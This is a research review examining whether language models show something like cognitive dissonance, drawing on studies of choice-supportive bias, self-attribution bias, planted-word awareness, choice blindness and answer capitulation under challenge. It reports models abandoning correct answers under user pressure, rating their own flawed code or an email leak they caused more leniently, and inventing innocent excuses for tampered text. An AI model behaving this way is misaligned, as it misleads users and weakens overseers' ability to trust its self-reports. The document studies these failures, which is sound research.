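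A higher total is meant to indicate more contradiction and inconsistency, but coherent replies score high on internal consistency, and replies with fewer inconsistencies score high on context sensitivity. If we add the scales as described, a coherent, stable and well-explained reply with no contradictions scores 7 out of 11, while a reply that flatly contradicts itself, makes no sense and offers no justification scores 4. Some of the scales would have to be reversed before the total could measure dissonance.

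Even with that corrected, the rubric would describe the text but reveal little about its cause. A scoring model can count the contradictory replies among thousands, and the counts would be useful if human readers agreed with a sample of its judgements. But it cannot determine whether a long justification is a reaction to the contradiction, because assistants justify all sorts of answers at length. Testing that would require matched scenarios without a conflict, and others in which the conflicting statements came from someone else. The scoring model may also have preferences, as Claude did when Lehr and colleagues wanted it to judge how persuasive the pro-Putin essays were. In the rubric study, the scorer belonged to the same Llama family as one of the models it was scoring.

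### Newer models

The Putin experiment and the reruns by Cummins and colleagues both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. Researchers have tested related effects in newer models but have not repeated the comparison between giving the model a choice and giving it an order.

GPT-4o's results may not hold for newer models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, from March 2026, gave people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same evidence in different orders and asked how guilty the suspect was. All three gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The essay effect could shrink in the same way, and the much smaller choice effect might vanish.

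Context carry-over also appears to remain strong in some later models. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether a model's stated beliefs change as it reads or as another party tries to persuade it. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7 per cent of cases when the persuader offered relevant information and in 65.7 per cent when it appealed to empathy. Claude 4's shifted much less, partly because it often refused to discuss the safety questions. These shifts are not necessarily errors, since relevant information can be a good reason to change one's mind. But they show that a model can express quite different views late in a conversation without having argued for them itself.

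Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use the language of dissonance, but to describe a model's response to outside evidence. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o on 12 health claims. Some claims were clearly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and others were broadly right but too absolute. The model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and wrote a counter-claim that contradicted its own position. It then saw its original view next to the counter-claim. The prompt attributed the counter-claim to a source, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and to evidence, ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

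Their measure, Trust Elasticity, is the number of points the model moves towards the counter-claim, divided by the product of the source's rank and the evidence's rank, each from 1 to 4. A model that moves one point because of a pilot study cited by a Reddit user scores 1, while a model that moves the same distance because of a large trial reported by the World Health Organization scores 1/16. A high score therefore indicates that the model gives way to weak support, which is closer to capitulation than to dissonance.

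On clearly false claims, the models mostly held firm, with average shifts from 0.02 for Qwen to 0.26 for Llama. They moved further on the other claims, where there was more to concede. None showed a consistent "backfire" effect, in which a model moves further away from the counter-claim. This is some evidence against one kind of defensiveness, though the prompts only asked for a fresh rating and did not accuse the model of anything. The experiment also cannot show whether having given an answer makes a model more inclined to keep it, because the prompts always presented the earlier view as the model's own, never as someone else's.

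## Experiments on whether an answer counts as the model's own

People feel dissonance about things they said or did, and they usually know which things those are. It is less clear what makes a statement a language model's own. The statement may appear in the model's turn of the conversation, the prompt may name the model as its author, or the model may have generated it. All three are true in an ordinary chat, but an experimenter can separate them. The dispute over GPT-4o's Putin essays did not settle whether any of these conditions changes the model's later judgements. Other experiments have found that they can, although the changes don't always look like dissonance.

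### Sticking with an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, invented this adviser and had it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. They also either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The model then gave a final answer.

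People cannot forget an answer on request, but the model's only record of its first answer was the text in its context window. When the researchers overwrote that text, the model had to answer from scratch, while they still knew its first choice and how confident it had been.

They didn't ask the model how confident it was, but calculated its confidence from the scores it gave to "a" and "b" when it had to write one of them. They divided these scores by a constant, then converted them into probabilities. They had fitted the constant on 40,000 other questions to bring confidence closer to actual accuracy, so that ideally answers with 80 per cent confidence would be right 80 per cent of the time.

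Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions of the experiment. It changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible first answer, though it sometimes changed a hidden one. Its confidence in its first choice was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden, and about 21 points too high with it visible. The words "My answer is b" contained no new information about the city, so the effect of showing them is a choice-supportive bias.

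Gemma was not just copying its earlier answer without looking at the question again. The researchers gave it an easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these planted errors but only 8.8 per cent of its own correct answers. The researchers also tested whether the bias arose because text in the prompt outweighs facts the model has to recall from training. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before, with Gemma changing its mind in 33.2 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 17.2 per cent when it was visible.

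The test most relevant to dissonance changed only who the prompt said had given the first answer. When the prompt credited that answer to another model of similar size, Gemma gave a different answer in 31.3 per cent of cases with the first answer hidden and 33.2 per cent with it visible. The difference was not significant, so the bias was no longer detectable. Context carry-over alone would not predict this, because the same letter was in the context whichever model was credited.

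However, the new prompt also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt didn't mention Gemma's own accuracy. An answer of unknown accuracy is easy to disregard, whoever gave it. A cleaner experiment would give Gemma the same accuracy figure for itself and the other model, such as 75 per cent on these questions. Ownership is still the more natural explanation, but this control doesn't quite isolate it.

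Even if ownership explains the bias, the model may not be resolving a conflict, because its confidence rose when nobody had disagreed with it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer may stand in for the evidence that led to it, much as someone who finds an old note in their own handwriting may assume they had a good reason for writing it. This is close to Bem's self-perception theory, which does not require discomfort.

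### How far contrary advice should move a model

The same experiment has a benchmark for how much a model should change its mind. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time recommends a. There are two ways this could have happened:

- b is correct and the adviser is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- a is correct and the adviser is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

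The probability that b is correct, given the advice, is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would lower its confidence by 17 percentage points and keep its answer.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner on average. If that average applied exactly to this example, its confidence would fall by about 43 points to 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. Confidence would fall to 23 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 39 per cent for GPT-4o. When the adviser agreed with them, the models' confidence rose only 1.08 to 1.26 times as much as it should have.

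The formula also implies that, with two options, the ideal reasoner changes its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser who is right 50 per cent of the time is no better than chance and should not have changed the model's answers at all, but Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 77 per cent. With advisers who were right 60 and 70 per cent of the time, it did so until its confidence reached 92 and 96 per cent.

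The table shows how often each model changed its answer when the adviser disagreed, with the model's first answer hidden or visible. The last column compares the model's loss of confidence with the ideal loss when its first answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues could not calculate this for OpenAI's o1-preview because OpenAI does not provide the necessary scores.

| Model | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer visible | Loss of confidence compared with ideal |
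|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. Without advice, seeing its own answer reduced the rate at which it changed that answer from 35.2 to 0.7 per cent, but seeing the answer made hardly any difference when an adviser disagreed. The Putin experiments also used GPT-4o, so its tendency to follow its own earlier text there does not necessarily mean that it would stick to that text when challenged.

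The researchers argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain these results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it.

Learned deference could still explain the difference. In the conversations that models learn from, someone who brings up a different answer is often pointing out a mistake, whereas agreement calls for no response. A model could learn the asymmetry from this pattern.

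### Rating its own work

Kumaran and colleagues removed the bias by telling the model that someone else had answered, but telling a model that it wrote something does not necessarily create the bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the code appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the comparison, the same code was in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

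Models rated the same work more favourably when it was in their own turn, and their ratings of bad work rose the most. When the code was in a user's message, 99 per cent of the time the model rated a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests above a randomly chosen one that failed. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

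Telling the model in the prompt that it had written the code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing another model's code in the rating model's turn also had little effect in the coding tests, although some bias remained in tests of computer use. The full effect occurred only when the model had actually written the code and the code appeared in its own turn.

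This experiment is some of the best evidence that ownership matters. A model may not notice the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, but that would affect the baseline too, since the same model rated the same code there. The bias may also help explain why models sometimes miss errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. But nobody confronted these models with a contradiction, so the experiment shows a tendency that could contribute to defensiveness, not that the models were defensive.

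Real authorship can matter only if a model responds differently to its own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a difference in how uncertain models are about the next word. They had five post-trained models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain when continuing its own answer than when continuing another model's. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without post-training showed almost no difference. In OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, the difference appeared after the first stage of post-training, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After later stages, it also appeared for text elsewhere.

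Post-training therefore seems to make models sensitive to their own writing, but this could just be familiarity. A model's own text consists of words to which it assigned high probability, and G. and Lindsey found that a run of unsurprising words reduces uncertainty even without post-training. People, too, can find their own prose easier to read than a stranger's without feeling any need to defend it.

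A model can even be less attached to a decision if it made the decision itself. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, in which people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive with $20 million to split between two divisions of a company. When the previously funded division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if it had made the original choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

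The prompts differed in more than ownership. Only the model that had made the original choice was told that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which might have made it more cautious. In a later version, the model put 69 per cent of the money into a failing division, but it was playing a vice-president who had championed that division for decades and had a financial reason to keep investing because he held stock options tied to it. The researchers ran no matching version without these pressures. Like Bose's null result on sunk costs, these results give little evidence that models defend a bad investment simply because they chose it.

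### Accepting someone else's choice

In choice blindness experiments, researchers present people with a choice they didn't make as if it were their own. In the best-known one, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. The participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first adapted this to people comparing chatbot replies, since such comparisons are commonly used as data for post-training. Fifty participants missed 91 per cent of 200 swaps, and some gave detailed reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected.

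Wu then tested fifteen models. Each chose the better of two replies and explained why. If it had chosen Response B, the next message might say "Great, so you preferred Response A" and ask what made A stronger. A control condition used the same wording with the correct letter. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent.

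Most of the models therefore did far better than people, but the comparison is unfair because the models still had their original choice and the reasons for it in the context window, while the human participants could no longer see theirs. A model only had to compare two pieces of text to notice the swap.

To test how much the reasons mattered, Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice in the first turn. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account in 51.7 per cent of cases, up from 1.5 per cent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still detected nearly every swap. If DeepSeek-R1 could identify its preference without the transcript, leaving out the written reasons should have made little difference. It seems to have detected swaps by relying on its earlier argument, which favoured the other reply.

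The six models that still noticed may not have had self-knowledge either. They could have reread the letter, which was still in the context, or judged the two replies again and reached the same verdict. A fairer test of self-knowledge would remove the letter as well. Even then, the experimenter would have to rule out that the model was making the choice again.

Accepting the false account may also not show blindness, because a user who asks why Response A is better is asking for an argument for A, and a model may supply one even if it could have identified its earlier choice. In one of Wu's pilot trials, DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for a confusing tangent. In a person, this would seem to be rationalising, but a model that writes whatever argument it is asked for would produce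 the same text.

Another condition, in which the user named the model's choice correctly but openly pressed it to change, suggests that deference explains much of the behaviour. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent across the thirteen models Wu could include. Many models would therefore correct a false statement about their choice but abandon the choice itself under pressure. They were also more likely to accept a swap when their original preference had been weak.

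### Words planted in a model's mouth

An experimenter can also write part of a model's turn and see whether the model accepts the words as its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

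Lindsey then altered the model's internal activity by adding a pattern he had linked to the idea of bread while the model was reading the original sentence, before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word much less often and made up reasons for having chosen it. In the bread example, the model gave such a strange explanation that it then backed away from it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the right pattern after the planted word.

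The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by checking the word against its earlier internal activity, which Lindsey interprets as something like an intention. Alternatively, the added pattern may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" became a reasonable response to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, but a model could copy the sentence correctly and still make different associations with it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and depended on where in the network Lindsey intervened.

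G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that the start of its answer had been planted. They also got the model to accept a planted answer as its own by making the stored question match it. This worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently worked out who had written the answer only when it needed to report on it.

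This process was separate from the drop in uncertainty that models show on their own text. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change that overlapped with the model's internal measures of surprise and uncertainty, the model's answer about whether it had written the text did not change. A model's statement about whether it wrote something may therefore reveal little about whether it treats the text as its own in other ways.

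Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found the same separation in behaviour. They asked models simple questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They then planted the opposite answer in the model's turn and asked whether any of its text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of the planted answers, depending on their form, and never attributed its own text to someone else. When the researchers planted a complete earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the planted text in 28 per cent of cases.

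Changes in writing style mostly affected whether Claude models identified the planted text, while a conflict with their usual preference mostly affected whether they returned to that preference. In a dissonance experiment that plants a contradiction, a model that reads a planted statement in favour of blockbusters and then chooses indie games may therefore just be giving the answer it nearly always gives, rather than resolving a conflict in favour of its real view.

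The researchers also found that GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. People also tend to take credit for success and distance themselves from failure. But a model that usually succeeds could reasonably treat failure as evidence that another system did the work. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such tendency on the coding tasks and disowned most of its own successes as well.

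Models rarely mention tampering unless someone asks. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tampered with the answers of 19 open-weight models as they wrote them. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each model was tested on 10,100 combinations of a factual question and a replacement word. Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 per cent of the affected replies contained a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand contained a statement that a word had been switched.

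All 19 models were nevertheless worse at predicting the text after a switch. Cetoli measured this as a rise in surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the next word. The average rise ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, which means that typical probabilities fell by between 6 and 42 per cent. The models with the largest rises were not the ones that commented most on the odd word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but commented in only 13 per cent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B commented in 46 per cent with a rise of just 0.18.

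When the models did explain the odd word, they usually invented an innocent cause. After "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, one version of Qwen2.5 apologised and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" Another blamed a typo in the user's question, and Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful. The models had not written the odd words themselves, yet they gave the same apologies and excuses that might look like dissonance after a real contradiction.

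The benchmark was a hard test of awareness because the program also corrupted the models' attempts to describe the problem. Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Cetoli did not test the same odd words in a user's text, where they would presumably also make the next words harder to predict. The rise in surprisal therefore shows that the models reacted to strange text, but not that they recognised a departure from what they had intended to write.

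### Choices that never existed

A model can also seem to contradict an earlier decision it never made. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When later asked which they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options.

Every run had exactly the same text up to the final question, so the model was in the same state each time. It cannot have secretly chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another, because nothing that could have stored the choice differed between the runs. The answers differed only because the software picked one of several possible numbers at random when the model answered. If the model said 3 when first asked and 7 a few turns later, neither answer would contradict a secret earlier choice, because there was none,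 even though the model would seem to have changed its mind or lied.

The models reliably kept a secret choice when one existed. When the prompt told them that their secret choice was option 8, they later gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option and added its pick to the conversation, it kept to that option in about 99 per cent of cases. Its explanations also matched the pick, even though the pick was partly random. A model can therefore give a sensible reason for a choice even if that reason played no part in making it.

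Models may still settle on some things before they write them. G. and Lindsey found that, when asked to think of a food, a post-trained model tends to favour the same few topics from the outset. But this leaning is the same in every run, which is different from making a particular choice in one conversation. A model that writes private notes before answering could also record a real choice in them. If the notes stayed in its context, an experimenter with access to them could check whether a later answer contradicted them.

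## Tests of how models respond when their answers are challenged

Researchers usually study how models respond to criticism by asking a question with a known answer, disputing the model's reply and asking for another answer. They then compare both answers with the correct one. This makes it practical to run thousands of trials, because nobody has to judge whether an excuse is defensive or an apology excessive. The results differ so much between models that no single description would be accurate for all of them.

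### Four outcomes of a challenge

The answers before and after the challenge can each be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. If both are right, the model has held firm. If a right answer becomes wrong, the model has capitulated, and if a wrong answer becomes right, it has corrected itself. If both are wrong, the challenge hasn't helped.

A flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge, does not show whether the answers got better or worse. On 200 questions, a flip rate of 10 per cent could mean that the model corrected 20 wrong answers or abandoned 20 right ones.

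Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted the outcomes separately. They gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. Developers have since released newer models, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current systems.

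| Model | Right at first | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" | Corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with 131 right answers. When told "You are wrong!", it abandoned 93 of them and corrected 11 mistakes, which left it with 49. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 right answers and also corrected 11 mistakes, so its total fell only from 169 to 166.

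The capitulation rate is the share of right answers that a model abandoned when challenged, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected. Claude abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers (71 per cent), and Gemini abandoned 14 of 169 (8 per cent). Claude corrected 11 of its 69 wrong answers (16 per cent), and Gemini corrected 11 of 31 (35 per cent).

These correction rates are a poor measure of openness to criticism. A model told "You are wrong!" isn't given the right answer, so it can accept the criticism and still answer incorrectly. Claude remained wrong on 58 of its 69 mistakes, but in many of those cases it may have switched to a different wrong answer. We would need to count those switches to know whether Claude was more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones.

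GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers after "Are you sure?" but only 30 after the stronger challenge, "You are wrong!", so pushing harder does not always make a model give way more. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that the two phrases trigger different conversational habits. They tested only one wording of each challenge, so it's hard to know whether GPT-5.2 reacted to doubt in general or to the specific phrase "Are you sure?"

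Saadat and Nemzer also combined the outcomes into a score from 0 to 100. A question earns two points if both answers are right, one if only one is right and none if both are wrong. The score is therefore the average of the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. For Claude, these were 65.5 and 24.5 per cent, which gives a score of 45. The score has the same problem as flip rates, because abandoning a right answer earns the same point as correcting a wrong one. A model that abandoned 50 right answers and corrected 50 wrong ones would score the same as if it had kept all its answers.

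Their measure of confidence has a similar weakness. They asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added the rating to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini came first with 13,795 points, which they interpret as good calibration. But with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time. Gemini may have held firm because it could tell which of its answers were right, or because it was highly confident in nearly all of them.

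### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Models also change their answers when nobody has objected, because they get another chance at the problem and their word choice is partly random. To measure this, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) included a control condition in *Geometric Parrots*. They used a program to draw images of objects such as stacks of blocks and gear trains, so they knew the exact answer to every question about the images.

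A September 2026 study put ten models' earlier answers back into the conversation and added a new message from the user. In the control condition, the message was "Please give your final answer." In the other conditions, the user said "Actually the answer is X", said the same with a reason, or asked "Are you sure about that? I think it might be different." X was the correct answer if the model had first answered incorrectly, and an incorrect one otherwise.

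Jawaid and colleagues then subtracted the rate at which each model changed its answers in the control condition from the rate after a challenge. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, abandoned 8.3 per cent of its right answers when challenged and 2.1 per cent in the control condition, a difference of 6.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Right answers abandoned when challenged | After subtracting control | Wrong answers corrected when challenged | After subtracting control |
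|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.3% | 6.2 | 37.5% | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13.1% | 10.8 | 31.3% | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 36.2 | 52.2% | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0% | 37.9 | 61.4% | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.3% | 66.4 | 59.9% | 53.3 |
| Inkling | 72.8% | 72.8 | 61.8% | 58.2 |

Across 32,270 challenges, adjusted capitulation ranged from about 6 points for Gemini to 73 for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. Gemini also had the lowest adjusted correction rate, although it had corrected 22 per cent of its mistakes when simply asked for a final answer, compared with 3 per cent for Grok. Without the adjustment, Gemini ended up with the right answer more often than Grok.

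Gemini still seems harder to persuade than Grok. If it would have corrected the same 22 per cent of its mistakes without being challenged, the challenges led it to correct about a fifth of the rest, compared with 29 per cent for Grok.

Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, abandoned 68 per cent of its right answers and corrected 60 per cent of its wrong ones, so it seems mostly to have deferred to the user whether or not its answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses depended more on whether its answer was right: it abandoned 39 per cent of its right answers and corrected 61 per cent of its wrong ones. These comparisons are rough, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder than the ones it gets right.

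The difficulty of the question affected some models much more than others. When challenged on questions that only required looking at the image, such as counting the blocks in a stack, Grok abandoned 2 per cent of its right answers. It abandoned 26 per cent when it had to work out what would happen if part of the scene changed. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned about 70 per cent of its right answers on both kinds of question. Uncertainty could explain Grok's pattern, but deference is a better explanation for Claude's, since difficulty made little difference to how often it gave way.

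All ten models made the fewest corrections on the questions about a changed scene. Jawaid and colleagues conclude that a model that can't do the reasoning also can't use the correct answer when the user supplies it. But a model can repeat the user's answer without doing that reasoning. The models may have worked through the problem again, made the same mistake and given their own result more weight than the user's.

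In another experiment, the models saw answers from three other models before giving their final one. Every model gave in more when Jawaid and colleagues invented three identical answers with identical justifications than when it saw the other models' real answers. With the invented answers, even Gemini corrected its mistakes 77 points more often than in the control condition. This can't be compared directly with its 15-point increase after a user's challenge, because the questions were different, but it suggests that Gemini doesn't generally resist correction.

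Jawaid and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to low wherever they could, and the same models might resist challenges better with more reasoning.

### Repeated challenges

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help them defend a right answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine of them on 700 multiple-choice questions and followed each right answer with eight challenges in random order, including insults, claims of expertise and "Most people disagree with this." In one challenge, the user pretended to agree with the model but named a wrong option, much as Wu's choice-blindness test attributed to models preferences they hadn't expressed.

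OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave a wrong answer at some point in 30 of 621 conversations, or 5 per cent. Claude 4.5, which had the most right answers at the start, did so in 347 of 664, or 52 per cent. GPT-5.2 gave way in 13 per cent of its conversations over all eight rounds, whereas in Saadat and Nemzer's test it abandoned 54 per cent of its right answers after a single "Are you sure?" The two tests used different questions and possibly different settings, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of how the same model will do on another.

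Naming a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective against most of them.

When models abandoned a correct answer, they most often returned to it a few rounds later, while the user was still objecting. In 94 conversations, Claude 4.5 switched between right and wrong answers at least three times. Someone who had resolved a conflict by changing their mind would have little reason to change it back under the same pressure, so the switching looks more like a separate reaction to each message.

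To compare the nine models with GPT-4o, Li and colleagues used a score that gives each round less than half the weight of the one before. Suppose each round counts 0.4 times as much as the previous one. If a model loses 1 point for a wrong answer in one round, it loses at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 points for wrong answers in all later rounds together. A model that gives one wrong answer and then recovers would therefore score worse than one that first goes wrong a round later and never recovers.

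On this measure, eight of the nine did significantly better than GPT-4o, with fairly small effects (d from 0.12 to 0.40). The exception was Claude 4.5, whose average accuracy over the eight rounds was lower than GPT-4o's, at 86 per cent against 91. However, each model only faced challenges on the questions it had answered correctly. Claude had answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 78 per cent, so Claude probably had to defend more answers to hard questions. The test also can't measure whether models correct their mistakes when challenged, since a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score.

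Li and colleagues sorted the failures into types such as "self-doubt", "social conformity" and "reasoning fatigue". Most of these labels depend only on what the user had written, although they sound like states of mind. For instance, a wrong answer counts as self-doubt if it follows "Are you sure?" and as social conformity if it follows "Most people disagree". The researchers identified fatigue from answers that kept switching, so Claude's 94 cases of fatigue unsurprisingly match the 94 conversations in which it kept switching.

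They also tried to make the models' answers more stable by writing a confidence figure next to each earlier answer. GPT-5.1 was 98.5 per cent accurate without these figures. Its accuracy fell slightly when the figures were based on its own word probabilities and rose to 98.9 per cent when they were random. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to think that accurate information about its own confidence helped the model decide when to keep its answer.

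A University of Arizona study tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations where the user repeated false claims. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, according to University of Arizona News (*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*). All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, and some went back and forth on the same statement. Four corrected every error when given a second chance.

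DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade, mainly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. This result may reflect its style more than how easily it changes its position. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, said the same problems had persisted through three years of study, but results from models this old can't show whether current models still have them.

### The UNESCO test on climate facts

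UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90 per cent of neutral questions correctly, according to *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026).

In one experiment, researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes three kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a false claim of expertise and made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their right answers, mostly at the first objection. Repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

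That range would be surprisingly narrow for individual models, since the ten in Jawaid and colleagues' test differed by more than 60 points. It may instead be a range of averages for different kinds of pressure. Illingworth points out that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results for individual models.

Illingworth therefore ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same kinds of pressure. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them when Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. That is a weaker concession than endorsing the claim. The test was small, but it suggests that not all current chatbots give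 way at the first objection.

### Beliefs that ought to be hard to shift

People often protect their most important beliefs by changing something else. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models do something similar by trying to get them to abandon five facts: the Earth is round, the Apollo landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4.

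The tests covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data, criticised how the model argued, or used its earlier concessions against it. The user offered no evidence against the facts themselves.

Every model eventually gave way. Models from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough for all of them. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 often resisted those appeals but gave way after longer philosophical arguments. In a typical argument, the user first got the model to admit that it couldn't independently check its training data, then insisted that it therefore had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, including the false one.

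The design can show that each model could be made to give way, but not how easily a user could do this. A model counted as giving way if it either endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement. One success in five runs was enough, and Sokol and colleagues tried new strategies when a model resisted. They also set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so five runs along the same path are far from independent tests. They excluded openly hypothetical replies, but acknowledge that a model might have been playing along without saying so.

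They point out that no model that gave way kept its belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, but this is true by definition, because giving way meant dropping the belief. They also didn't test people, or run the same arguments against minor beliefs. If a model gave up a trivial fact after two turns and 2 + 2 = 4 only after fifteen, it would be protecting arithmetic to some degree, even if it eventually gave up both. Dissonance theory predicts this kind of difference, and the study can't rule it out.

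### Where yielding arises in training

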